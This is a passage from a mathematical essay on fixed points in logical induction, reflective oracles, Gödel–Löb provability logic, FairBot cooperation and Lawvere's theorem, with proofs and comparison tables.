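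| 8 | 0.0039 | 12/17 | 0.0010 |

This search works despite Baigger's map, because the market maker tests only the gain and never has to approximate a particular fixed point. At least one exact fixed point is also computable here. The fixed points are the solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, and by a theorem of Tarski's, any such system with a real solution has one whose coordinates are all roots of polynomials with rational coefficients, which are computable numbers.

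The search may be very slow, though. Let g be a map from the cube to itself, built from the operations that trading strategies may use, and suppose T buys g(V)(φ) − V(φ) shares of each sentence φ at prices V, selling when this number is negative. If g(V)(φ) is above V(φ), the purchase gains (g(V)(φ) − V(φ)) × (1 − V(φ)) in worlds where φ is true. This is at least the square of g(V)(φ) − V(φ), because g(V)(φ) is at most 1. Similarly, a sale gains at least the square in worlds where φ is false. In some world, every sentence T buys is true and every sentence it sells is false, so no trade loses money there. If V passes the test, each square is then at most 2⁻ⁿ, so g changes each price by at most 2⁻ⁿᐟ² and V is an approximate fixed point of g. Nash's continuous map uses only permitted operations, so a strategy can make the market maker solve a game with many players. A market maker that was fast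 for every strategy would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their algorithm. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They also expect a trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but leave this as an open problem.

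"Logical Induction" proves that no logical inductor has a computable bound on how long it takes to recognize theorems. Suppose a program could compute a day f(φ, ε) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. To decide whether φ is a theorem, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a number b and a day after f(φ, 1/b) on which the price is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ has no proof, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Exactly one of the searches would end, which would tell us whether φ is a theorem, but no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems.

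### A search for a reflective oracle

A market maker's prices for one day are final once they pass the test. But a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries consistently, and later calculations can refute any finite set of its answers. Leike and colleagues therefore use a search that can revise earlier choices.

Given a numbering q₁, q₂, q₃, ... of the queries, a k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ such assignments, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2 and 729 for k = 3.

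To test one of them, run the program in each of the first k queries for k steps. If it makes a query with assigned value v, it receives 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative numbers count as 0. Otherwise it stops without an output. It also stops if it makes a query beyond the first k. Since it can only lose probability this way, the results are lower estimates of its chances of outputting 1 and 0. The partial oracle passes if, for each of its queries (M, p):

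- the assigned value is 1 whenever the estimate for output 1 is above p, and
- the assigned value is 0 whenever the estimate for output 0 is above 1 − p.

This takes finitely many steps to check. For the liar with threshold 1/2, only the values 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ pass once k is large enough for the program to finish.

A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if no value on the first k queries changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The search starts with k = 1 and repeatedly picks an extension that passes the test. If there is none, it returns to the previous level and tries another choice. Later changes to a value add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the test subtracts that amount. The 2016 definition subtracts only half as much, so the estimates could fall from one level to the next, even though the proof requires that they don't. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form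 (Un)Known Games* correctly subtracts the full 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose q₁ is the query whether a program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and the program runs for 100 steps before it outputs 1. Any value for this query passes the test up to level 99. At level 100 the value must be 1, and a search that started with 0 or 1/2 cannot reach 1 by the permitted small changes. It has to try every other extension of its first choice and then return to level 1. A program that has not halted yet might still halt later, so the search's first answer is never guaranteed to be final.

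Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The choices at level 1 therefore eventually stop changing, then those at level 2, and so on. Each query's value converges along the final sequence of choices. The limit O is reflective, because if a program outputs 1 with probability above p when run with O, the estimates of that probability eventually rise above p, and from then on the query's value must be 1. Some reflective oracle is therefore limit computable, and so are the equilibrium strategies that agents compute with it.

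### Whether the search proves that an oracle exists

To show that the search never runs out of options, Leike and colleagues assume that a reflective oracle exists, which is proved with Kakutani's theorem. Rounding that oracle's probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ for each k gives an infinite chain of partial oracles that pass the test. Wyeth and colleagues make the same assumption. Leike and colleagues describe their argument as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The algorithm is constructive, but the proof that it works still depends on the existence proof that uses Kakutani's theorem, which it was meant to replace.

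A finite-dimensional argument can fill this gap. We choose a number K and replace the program in each of the first K queries with a cut-off version that runs for at most K steps. The cut-off version outputs 0 if it has not finished by then or makes a query beyond the first K. Its other queries are about the cut-off versions. This gives a finite, closed set of queries in which each program makes at most K calls. The construction by Fallenstein and colleagues turns this set into a game with K(2K + 1) players, or 210 for K = 10. The game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, which gives an oracle that is reflective on the set.

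For each k up to K, rounding the oracle's first k probabilities to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ gives an oracle that passes the test at level k. If the estimate for output 1 is above p, the cut-off program's actual probability of outputting 1 is also above p, so the original oracle answers 1 with certainty. If the estimate for output 0 is above 1 − p, the cut-off program outputs 1 with probability below p, so the original oracle answers 0 with certainty. Rounding doesn't change the answer in either case. The rounded oracles form a chain of length K.

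Chains of every finite length therefore exist, and each partial oracle has only finitely many extensions. By König's lemma, there is then an infinite chain, whose limit is a reflective oracle. This proof needs Nash's theorem, and hence Brouwer's, only in finitely many dimensions. Only König's lemma involves infinitely many choices at once, and the search carries out that step in the limit.

### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

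No reflective oracle is computable. Suppose an ordinary program could compute, to any required precision, the probability that a reflective oracle O answers 1 to each query. Let D be a program that computes this probability for the query (D, 1/2) to within 1/3, then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. D always halts and uses no randomness, so O must answer the query with D's output, with probability 1. But an error of at most 1/3 is small enough to distinguish probability 0 from probability 1, so D outputs the opposite of O's answer, which is a contradiction.

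Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Let O be the limit-computable oracle from their search, and suppose some program H with access to O outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if a given program halts and below 1/2 if it does not. Querying O about whether H outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 would then decide halting. A program that can decide halting can also compute anything limit computable. For example, it can find a stage after which the guesses at a limit-computable value never move by more than 1/6, by checking at each stage whether a search for a larger later move halts. A program D with access to O could therefore compute O's probability for the query (D, 1/2) and do the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction.

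This rules out any method that works with every reflective oracle, but some oracles can decide halting. For example, an oracle can assign an arbitrary value to a program that loops forever, and the digits of that value can list which programs halt.

Leike and colleagues attribute the result to the oracle's random answers, which they say remove enough information. The freedom to give any answer about programs that never halt would be enough by itself. In the consistent guessing problem, named by Scott Aaronson, we must answer 1 for every program that outputs 1 and 0 for every program that outputs 0, and may answer either way for the rest. The solutions are exactly the infinite branches of the tree behind Baigger's map. They involve no randomness, yet no single method for deciding halting works with all of them.

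An algorithm with access to a reflective oracle's probabilities can solve the consistent guessing problem. Given a machine M, it estimates to within 1/4 the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, 1/2), then guesses 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The guess is correct whenever M outputs 0 or 1, because the oracle then returns M's output with probability 1.

Computability theorists say that anything powerful enough to solve this problem has PA degree. The name comes from the equivalent task of extending the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) to a complete, consistent theory. Given consistent guesses, we can do this by going through the sentences in order. For each sentence φ, we take the program that searches for a proof of φ or of "not φ" from the axioms and the sentences accepted so far, and outputs 1 if it finds a proof of φ first or 0 if it finds a proof of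 "not φ" first. We accept φ if the guess for this program is 1, and "not φ" otherwise. If the theory so far settles φ, the guess must agree with it, so the theory stays consistent.

Anything of PA degree can also find an infinite branch of any infinite computable tree of 0–1 sequences, and hence a fixed point of any computable map of the square. Finding a reflective oracle also amounts to finding a branch of such a tree, if each of the oracle's values is written as a sequence of 0s and 1s. By the low basis theorem, every such tree has a branch that is low, meaning that deciding which programs with access to the branch halt is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. Some reflective oracle is therefore low, which strengthens the result of Leike and colleagues because anything low is limit computable but cannot decide halting.

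Every computable probability distribution is also computable with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any others are, and leave the question open. The theory of such trees suggests that none are, because for any uncomputable sequence, every infinite computable tree of this kind has a branch from which the sequence cannot be computed.

### Oracles with a time limit

Another way to make reflective oracles computable is to require correct answers only about programs that finish quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, an online post, first considers an oracle for programs that run in polynomial time, and shows that this limit is not strict enough. A program can take a number n and simulate a long calculation for n steps. If the calculation is unfinished, the program queries the oracle about its own output on input 2ⁿ. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only about n steps,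 so each run stays within its time limit, but the limit grows exponentially from one run to the next. The oracle would therefore have to give the correct result of any calculation that halts, however long it takes.

The post fixes one bound at the start on the running time and query length of every program in the chain. The oracle may answer anything about a program that exceeds the bound. A commenter objects that the post's existence proof is not rigorous, but the game of Fallenstein and colleagues provides the oracle if the programs are cut off at the bound. Only finitely many queries are then short enough to matter, and each program can make only a limited number of calls. A program can compute the oracle's probabilities, because they solve a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities. This doesn't lead to the contradiction in the earlier proof, because the program D would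 have to compute the oracle's answer within the time limit.

These oracles are still powerful. One program can run a few steps of a calculation and pass the intermediate state to the next program in a query, so a chain of short programs can complete a very long calculation if each state fits within the bound. The post also shows that a single query can solve problems whose solutions are easy to check. A program guesses m random bits and outputs 1 if they form a solution. If a solution exists, it outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ. The query should use a threshold strictly between 0 and 2⁻ᵐ, because at a threshold of 0 the oracle could answer either way when no solution exists.

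Computing the oracle takes far more resources than its users have. There are about 2ᴸ queries of length up to L, and the game needs several players for each one, so even limiting queries to 100 bits requires more than 10³⁰ players.

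## How fixed points in provability logic differ

Fixed points in provability logic are unique and can be calculated exactly by hand. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not guarantee uniqueness. The search for a reflective oracle never shows that an answer is final, and the market maker in logical induction finds prices that are only approximately fixed.

### Gödel–Löb logic

Logicians use provability logic to study what a theory can prove about its own proofs. The logic's formulas are built from letters such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and a box, □. If the theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), □A means "PA proves A". For example, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA can express these statements because numbers can encode proofs, and checking a proof is a calculation.

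The standard system is GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. Its axioms are:

- all formulas that are true by propositional logic alone, such as "p or not p"
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which means that if PA proves both A → B and A, it proves B
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's axiom

GL has two rules. From A and A → B we may infer B, and from a proved formula A we may infer □A.

Löb's axiom is the formal version of a theorem that Löb published in 1955, which states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. So PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A, even though the formula means only that A is true if PA proves it. If A is ⊥, the formula means that PA is consistent, and PA proves it only if PA proves ⊥. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA, that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

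In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. Those sentences may be about programs, which is how GL applies to games between programs.

### The diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem

Earlier sections used diagonalization to get sentences that mention their own price or probability. The diagonal lemma is the general statement. For any formula α(y) about a number y, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

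G ↔ α('G'),

where 'G' is the number that encodes G. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the standard proof. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. Let β(v) be the formula "α holds for d(v)", and let e be the code of β. Now take G to be β(e), which is the sentence "α holds for d(e)". By the definition of d, the number d(e) is the code of β(e), which is G itself. PA can verify this calculation, so it proves G ↔ α('G'). The proof uses the same trick as the self-printing program, which also applied a text to itself.

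The lemma does not make G unique. Suppose α(y) is "y is even". Every provable sentence with an even code is then a solution, and so is every refutable sentence with an odd code. This happens because provably equivalent sentences can have codes of different parity. But if PA proves A ↔ B, it also proves □A ↔ □B, and the uniqueness of fixed points in GL depends on this.

The diagonal lemma also gives a short proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A. Let L be a sentence for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → A). PA then proves each of the following:

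1. □L → □(□L → A), because L implies □L → A.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), by distributing the box in step 1.
3. □L → □□L, because PA can check any proof of L.
4. □L → □A, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □L → A, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because L is equivalent to step 5.
7. □L, because PA has just proved L.
8. A, from steps 5 and 7.

### The modal fixed-point theorem

A self-referential condition in GL has the form p ↔ A(p), where A(p) is a formula that contains p. The condition p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula satisfies p ↔ p. In the 1970s Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently found a restriction that rules out both cases. If every p in A(p) is inside a box, there is a formula D without p such that GL proves D ↔ A(D). Any two solutions are provably equivalent, and an algorithm can find one.

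When the condition contains no letter except p, we can find the solution by filling in a table. The table gives each formula a truth value at each level 0, 1, 2, and so on. The connectives work as usual within each level, and □X is true at a level if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □X is true there, even □⊥. GL proves a formula without letters exactly when it is true at every level. If PA proves nothing false, the formula's actual truth value is the one it has at all high enough levels.

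| Condition | Rough paraphrase | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | "I am not provable" | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | "I am provable" | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | "I am refutable" | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | "I am not refutable" | false | false | false | ⊥ |

In the first row, □p is true at level 0, so p is false there. Because p is false at level 0, □p is false at every higher level, so p is true at those levels. The formula ¬□⊥ has the same values, so it is the solution. Gödel's sentence, which he built to be equivalent to its own unprovability, is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence. To show that PA does not refute it either, Higuchi also assumes that PA never proves that a search will succeed when it won't. This matters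 because the sentence's negation, □⊥, means that a search for a contradiction succeeds.

Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. The second row shows that it is. PA proves □p → p for such a sentence p, so by Löb's theorem it proves p. The equivalence alone seems to fit both a provable truth and an unprovable falsehood, but Löb's theorem rules out the second.

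The table also shows why the solution is unique. Since p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each level depends only on its values at lower levels. As we fill in the row from left to right, there is only one possible value at each level.

A direct formula for the solution exists too. Suppose all occurrences of p are inside a single box, so that A(p) has the form C(□B(p)). The solution is then

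D = C(□B(C(⊤))).

For ¬□p, C is negation and B(p) is p, so D = ¬□¬⊤, which is ¬□⊥ again. Let E be □B(C(⊤)), so that D = C(E). To prove that D is a fixed point, it is enough to show that E is equivalent to □B(D), because then D = C(E) is equivalent to C(□B(D)), which is A(D).

- Suppose E holds. E begins with a box, so □E holds as well. Given E, the formulas C(E) and C(⊤) are equivalent, which means that D can replace C(⊤) inside E. This gives □B(D).
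- Suppose □B(D) holds. By the same replacement, PA proves that E implies B(C(⊤)). Since E is □B(C(⊤)), this has the form □X → X, where X is B(C(⊤)). Löb's axiom gives □X, which is E.

If A(p) has several boxes, we can eliminate them one at a time. The proof relies on Löb's axiom instead of the continuity and compactness used in the topological proofs.

We can also approach the solution by iteration. If two candidates agree at all levels below n, applying A to both makes them agree at level n too, so each iteration gets closer to the solution, as each traffic forecast did. For example, applying □p repeatedly, starting from ⊥, gives □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. These formulas are true at one, two and three levels respectively, so they approach ⊤ but never reach it, whereas the algebraic formula gives ⊤ immediately.

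### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses GL to study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of these programs, FairBot, searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because FairBot looks for proofs instead of running its opponent's code, it avoids an endless loop of mutual simulation.

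Let p mean that one FairBot cooperates with a second, and let q mean that the second cooperates with the first. PA can read their code, so it proves

p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

Suppose PA proves "p and q". Then it proves q, so p is true, and it proves p, so q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(p and q) → (p and q). By Löb's theorem it proves "p and q", so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so their source code can differ.

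Any theory as strong as PA that proves the two equivalences also proves that both players cooperate. PA proves them, so mutual defection is ruled out. It seems as consistent as mutual cooperation because the programs' code would make both defect if neither proof existed.

PA cannot always prove what FairBot will do. Against a program that always defects, the condition becomes p ↔ □⊥, so FairBot defects if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because this would amount to proving its own consistency. Someone who trusts PA can predict the move, but a program that relies on proofs in PA cannot.

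The idealized FairBot searches through all proofs, so it never finishes when no suitable proof exists. A practical version checks only proofs up to a fixed length. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough.

### Modal and topological fixed points compared

| | Fixed point in GL | Reflective oracle |
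|---|---|---|
| The fixed object | a formula, up to provable equivalence | an infinite list of probabilities |
| Condition for existence | p occurs only inside boxes | a compact convex space, and a correspondence with a closed graph and non-empty convex values |
| Number of solutions | exactly one | at least one, and in fact many |
| Method | substitution in finitely many steps | guesses that converge without a signal |
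| Liar | ¬□⊥ | the answer is 1 with probability 1/2 |
| Self-affirmation | ⊤ | the answer is 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1 |

In GL, a solution D can differ from the formula A(D), as long as GL proves them equivalent. Kakutani's theorem gives a point that belongs to the set the map assigns to it. A reflective oracle must also satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, because any program can query the oracle about any other, whereas a modal condition can be solved alone or in a small system like the one for two FairBots.

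GL avoids the liar by requiring every p on the right-hand side of a condition to be inside a box, which excludes p ↔ ¬p. A sentence equivalent to its own falsehood would also need a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The closest condition GL permits is p ↔ ¬□p, which is about provability, and provability can differ from truth. Reflective oracles allow the liar program because their answers can be random.

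The difference is clearest for self-affirmation, which has one solution in GL, while the program that copies the oracle's answer has three. In the level table, the box at level n depends only on lower levels, and every box is true at level 0, so the self-affirming sentence is true at level 0 and then at each higher level in turn. When a program copies the oracle's answer, the answer depends directly on itself, and there is no lower level to start from.

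The same difference affects cooperation. Suppose two programs each ask a reflective oracle whether the other cooperates with probability above 1/2, and each cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. They may both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with probability 1/2. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other. However, a reflective oracle answers questions that PA cannot settle, such as whether FairBot's counterpart will defect against a program that always defects.

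*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers a stricter FairBot that cooperates with the same probability as any opponent it faces. Its opposite, UnfairBot, cooperates with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. A match between the two would be a paradox if both had to choose with certainty, but if they can randomize, both cooperate with probability 1/2.

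In GL, we can replace both programs with versions that search for proofs. Let p mean that FairBot cooperates and q that UnfairBot does, with p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, p is true and q is false. At level 1, both are false, and from level 2 on, p is false and q is true. The solution is p = □⊥ and q = ¬□□⊥, so if PA proves nothing false, FairBot defects and UnfairBot cooperates. There is no paradox, but FairBot no longer matches its opponent, because UnfairBot cooperates and PA can't prove that it does.

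### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 F. William Lawvere published a theorem that covers many diagonal arguments. It concerns a table with one row and one column for each element of a set A, and with entries E(a, x) in a set B. If every permitted function from A to B appears as a row, then every permitted function g from B to itself has a fixed point.

The proof takes one line. Define h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which applies g to the entries on the diagonal. Some row a lists the values of h, so

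E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

and E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. The permitted functions have to include h for this to work. Lawvere stated the theorem for cartesian closed categories, which are settings where the permitted maps from one object to another themselves form an object. nLab calls the condition on the rows point-surjectivity.

If we permit all functions, no such table exists unless B has exactly one element. When B has two or more elements, some function moves every element of B, so the theorem rules out a complete table. Cantor's theorem is the case where B contains just 0 and 1. To get fixed points instead of contradictions, we have to permit fewer functions.

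Higuchi gives an example in which a complete table exists. Let A and B both be the collection of all sets of whole numbers. A function is permitted if each number in its output depends only on the presence of finitely many numbers in its input. We can describe any such function by a list of instructions and encode each instruction as a number, so a set of numbers encodes the whole function. In Higuchi's code, the set {14, 98} encodes the two instructions "always output 4" and "output 7 if the input contains 1 and 2". Since every permitted function has a code, each one has a fixed point. The function that replaces a set with its complement has no fixed point, but it isn't permitted, because its output depends on which numbers are absent.

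Solutions in GL are unique because of Löb's axiom and the requirement that p occur only inside a box. Diagonalization does not explain this uniqueness, since the function that adds 0 to a set is permitted and every set containing 0 is a fixed point of it.

Other applications of the theorem need similar care about what counts as a row and what counts as equal. For the diagonal lemma, the table must use the codes of formulas, because provably equivalent formulas can behave differently when we substitute their codes. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees only a fixed point in behaviour, meaning that some program computes the same function as its transformed version. For example, the function n ↦ n + 1 has no fixed point among numbers, but in any standard numbering of programs, there are two consecutive programs that compute the same function.

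### Can Brouwer's theorem come from Lawvere's?

Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asked whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. This question is known as the converse Lawvere problem. If such a map exists, the diagonal argument in Lawvere's theorem would show that every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem.

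Garrabrant's main motivation was a space of agents in which each agent observes another agent and takes one of two actions, with a probability that depends continuously on what it observes. The table assigns each agent its policy, and completeness means that every continuous policy has an agent that implements it. A commenter pointed out that continuous policies cannot play Matching Pennies perfectly, because the game's best responses are discontinuous.

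Cantor's argument needs a function that moves every point, and Brouwer's theorem shows that no continuous function from [0, 1] to itself does this, so the argument does not settle the question. A rotation of the circle does move every point, so Garrabrant concluded that any construction that would work equally well for the circle must be wrong.

Sam Eisenstat ruled out one strong version of the problem, in which the map is also one-to-one and has a continuous inverse. Lawvere's proof would then give each function f a fixed point that varies continuously with f, which is impossible. For small ε > 0, the only fixed point of (1 − ε)x is 0, and the only fixed point of (1 − ε)x + ε is 1. Both functions converge to the identity function as ε goes to 0, so a continuous choice would have to assign the identity function both 0 and 1.

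In comments on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons proved that X cannot be a locally compact Polish space, which rules out all finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces. He takes a continuous table and measures how quickly its entries can change within a bounded region. He then constructs a continuous function that changes faster than that at infinitely many places, so no row can match it.

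Simmons also gave a finite version. Suppose each agent has a description in bits and a yes-or-no policy that depends only on the first n bits of its opponent's description. There are 2^(2ⁿ) such policies, so agents that implement all of them need descriptions at least 2ⁿ bits long, or 1,024 bits for n = 10. An agent may therefore need a description much longer than the part of its opponent's description that its policy depends on.

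### Answers that use Kakutani's theorem

Reflective oracles solve a version of the problem in which computability replaces continuity. The bisection method described earlier gives a complete table, where the entry in row i and column n is the probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. Every function into [0, 1] that a program with the oracle can compute appears as a row. Eisenstat's circular derivation of Brouwer's theorem applies Lawvere's argument to this table.

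Eisenstat also solved the harder problem of the strict FairBot, which must respond to each opponent as the opponent responds to it, so its policy depends on its own source code. Garrabrant showed that this FairBot exists if the table is ubiquitous, meaning that any permitted way of assigning policies to agents agrees with the table for at least one agent. For programs with a reflective oracle, such an agent exists by the recursion theorem. Eisenstat agreed with a commenter that the table's completeness amounts to the existence of a universal machine, a familiar idea in computability theory.

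*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) gives another setting where Lawvere's argument works. It constructs a topos, an alternative mathematical universe with its own logic, in which a list indexed by the whole numbers contains every real number. Cantor's theorem that no such list exists fails there because the logic lacks the law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice.

Their construction starts with a sequence of numbers in [0, 1] that Joseph Miller discovered. We can number all programs that read a sequence μ and compute a real number. In Miller's sequence, the n-th term μ(n) equals the number program n computes from μ, provided that the result depends only on the values in μ, not on how we write them down. For example, some program reads the term at its own index n and computes 1 minus that term. Then μ(n) = 1 − μ(n), so μ(n) = 1/2, as with the liar.

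The existence proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. For a candidate sequence a, each program n has an interval of acceptable values. If the program computes a definite number from a, the interval contains only that number. If it never settles on a number, or its result depends on how we write the terms of a, the interval includes all the possibilities. Let F(a) be the set of sequences whose n-th term lies in the n-th interval for every n. This set is non-empty and convex, and the graph of F is closed. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem therefore implies that some sequence μ belongs to F(μ).

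In the topos, μ lists every number in [0, 1]. By a further argument, the whole numbers can also index a list of all sequences of numbers in [0, 1]. This list is a complete table for Lawvere's theorem, with the whole numbers as A and [0, 1] as B. Every map from [0, 1] to itself in the topos therefore has a fixed point, and the same argument works for cubes of any finite dimension and for [0, 1]^ℕ. Bauer and Hanson call it "ironic or fascinating" that such classical theorems help to build a universe with a non-classical logic. As with reflective oracles, the diagonal proof of Brouwer's theorem relies on a table built using Kakutani's theorem.

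### Attempts with ordinary topological spaces

In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) tried to avoid this circularity by using two topologies on one set. The points are sequences of 0s and 1s whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, much longer than ordinary infinite sequences. McCallum constructs a table in which each row is a continuous function under the coarser topology, and the row depends continuously on its label under the finer one. Here, Lawvere's argument also requires the diagonal entries to vary continuously under the coarser topology. Higuchi stresses that this continuity does not follow from the completeness of the table.

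McCallum asserts that the construction can meet this condition but gives few details, and Garrabrant's test with the circle reveals a problem. The theorem is stated for spaces that can shrink continuously to a point, which excludes the circle, but McCallum remarks that the proof makes no essential use of this requirement. The circle satisfies the other requirements, so the same proof would show that every rotation of the circle has a fixed point, which is false. The derivation of Brouwer's theorem is incomplete at best.

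The paper also claims a negative answer to Garrabrant's original question, for every topological space for which the question makes sense. The proof requires a continuous map of [0, 1] without a fixed point in a model of RCA₀, the base system of reverse mathematics. But Shioji and Tanaka showed that RCA₀ proves Brouwer's theorem for an interval, so no model of RCA₀ contains such a map, and McCallum's argument does not establish the negative answer. Simmons's theorem does not settle the question for topological spaces in general either, because it covers only locally compact Polish spaces.

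## The analysis that a training in logic leaves out

A course in mathematical logic prepares students for the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem, but usually not for Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems. *Computability and Logic*, a standard textbook by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, covers Turing machines, the compactness theorem, König's lemma, Gödel's theorems and the fixed points of provability logic. It has no chapter on continuous functions or convex sets. Herbert Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* has a section that uses infinitesimals to define continuity, but it does not cover Brouwer's theorem.

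Textbooks show what a logic course leaves out, but its students may have learned that material elsewhere. Students who come to logic through mathematics have usually taken real analysis, so the gap probably matters most for those who come from philosophy or computer science. Some logicians also study these theorems closely, as Shioji and Tanaka did in reverse mathematics. *Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem* (Schoen, 2021), from a talk series at Amsterdam's logic institute, gives an "almost constructive" proof.

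The evidence that the gap causes trouble is a handful of personal accounts, which show that it exists but not how common it is. In the online discussion *Brouwer's theorem*, metakuntyyy (2024) wanted to use Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem for work on game theory but had not yet learned the algebraic topology behind a common proof. A reader of the 2013 draft on Christiano's logic noticed that it cited Kakutani's theorem, which covers only finitely many dimensions, where it needed the extension by Fan or Glicksberg.

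### Where the proofs use each concept

Each of the following concepts is necessary for a particular step.

| Concept | Step that needs it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity on a cube | Brouwer's theorem gives prices that the price map leaves unchanged | A strategy that buys below 0.5 and sells from 0.5 up has no such price |
| Compactness | Some subsequence of approximate fixed points converges to a point of the set | On [0, 1), the approximate fixed points of x ↦ (x + 1)/2 converge to 1, which is not in the set |
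| Convexity | In Kakutani's proof, an average of points of F(z) belongs to F(z) | If F(1/2) = {0, 1}, the average 1/2 does not belong to it |
| Product topology | The space of all candidate oracles is compact | If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, some sequences of oracles have no convergent subsequence |
| Closed graph | A limit of allowed responses is an allowed response to the limit | With closed intervals in the reflection principle, this fails for Christiano's logic |
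| Density of the rationals | The market maker finds fractions close enough to the fixed point | With prices in whole cents, the search can fail |

The rationals are dense, meaning that every interval of real numbers, however short, contains a fraction. Prices in whole cents are not enough. For example, the strategy that buys 1 − 2p² shares at price p has its fixed point at about 0.7071. It can gain 0.6 cents at a price of 70 cents, about 0.58 cents at 71 cents, and more at every other whole-cent price. On day 8 the market maker may allow a gain of at most 0.39 cents, so it cannot use any whole-cent price.

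The closed-graph checks also rely on the set of sentences or programs being countable. They use only limits of sequences, which is enough in [0, 1]^ℕ because its topology comes from a metric. In some larger spaces, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences and still not be closed.

### Compactness arguments in logic

Readers trained in logic already know compactness in another form. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... can all be true together if every finite subset of them can.

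To prove it, for each n choose an assignment vₙ of truth values to the letters p₁, p₂, p₃, ... that makes the first n sentences true. Infinitely many of these assignments agree on p₁, infinitely many of those also agree on p₂, and so on. The values they agree on form an assignment v. Each sentence φₖ contains only finitely many letters, and v agrees on those letters with some vₙ where n ≥ k, so v makes φₖ true.

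If we write true as 1 and false as 0, this is the argument that gave a convergent subsequence in [0, 1]^ℕ, except that each coordinate has only two possible values. The proof of König's lemma uses the same method. For numbers in [0, 1], we also have to find each coordinate's limit by repeatedly halving the interval. The existence proof for Christiano's logic uses the logical compactness theorem to show that F(P) is non-empty, and it uses topological compactness because the fixed-point theorem requires it.

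Logic has no similar substitute for convexity. The set of all truth assignments is compact, and the map that reverses every truth value is continuous but has no fixed point. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the average of two truth assignments is generally not a truth assignment. These readers mainly need to learn how to work with averages and how the counting argument in Sperner's lemma leads to Brouwer's theorem.

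### Mistakes from reading the results as diagonal arguments

The fixed points in logical induction and reflective oracles differ from Gödel's sentence, which has an explicit construction and is unique up to provable equivalence. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems prove that a fixed point exists, but they don't construct it or show that it is unique. The difference is easy to miss because both constructions also use diagonalization to let sentences or programs refer to themselves.

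One resulting mistake is to speak of "the" reflective oracle, as if there were only one. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road consult different oracles, the first driver using one that would send both drivers left and the second using one that would send both right. Each oracle is correct about programs that call it, but the first driver goes left, the second goes right, and they crash every time. The theorems about equilibria avoid this by assuming that all players share one oracle.

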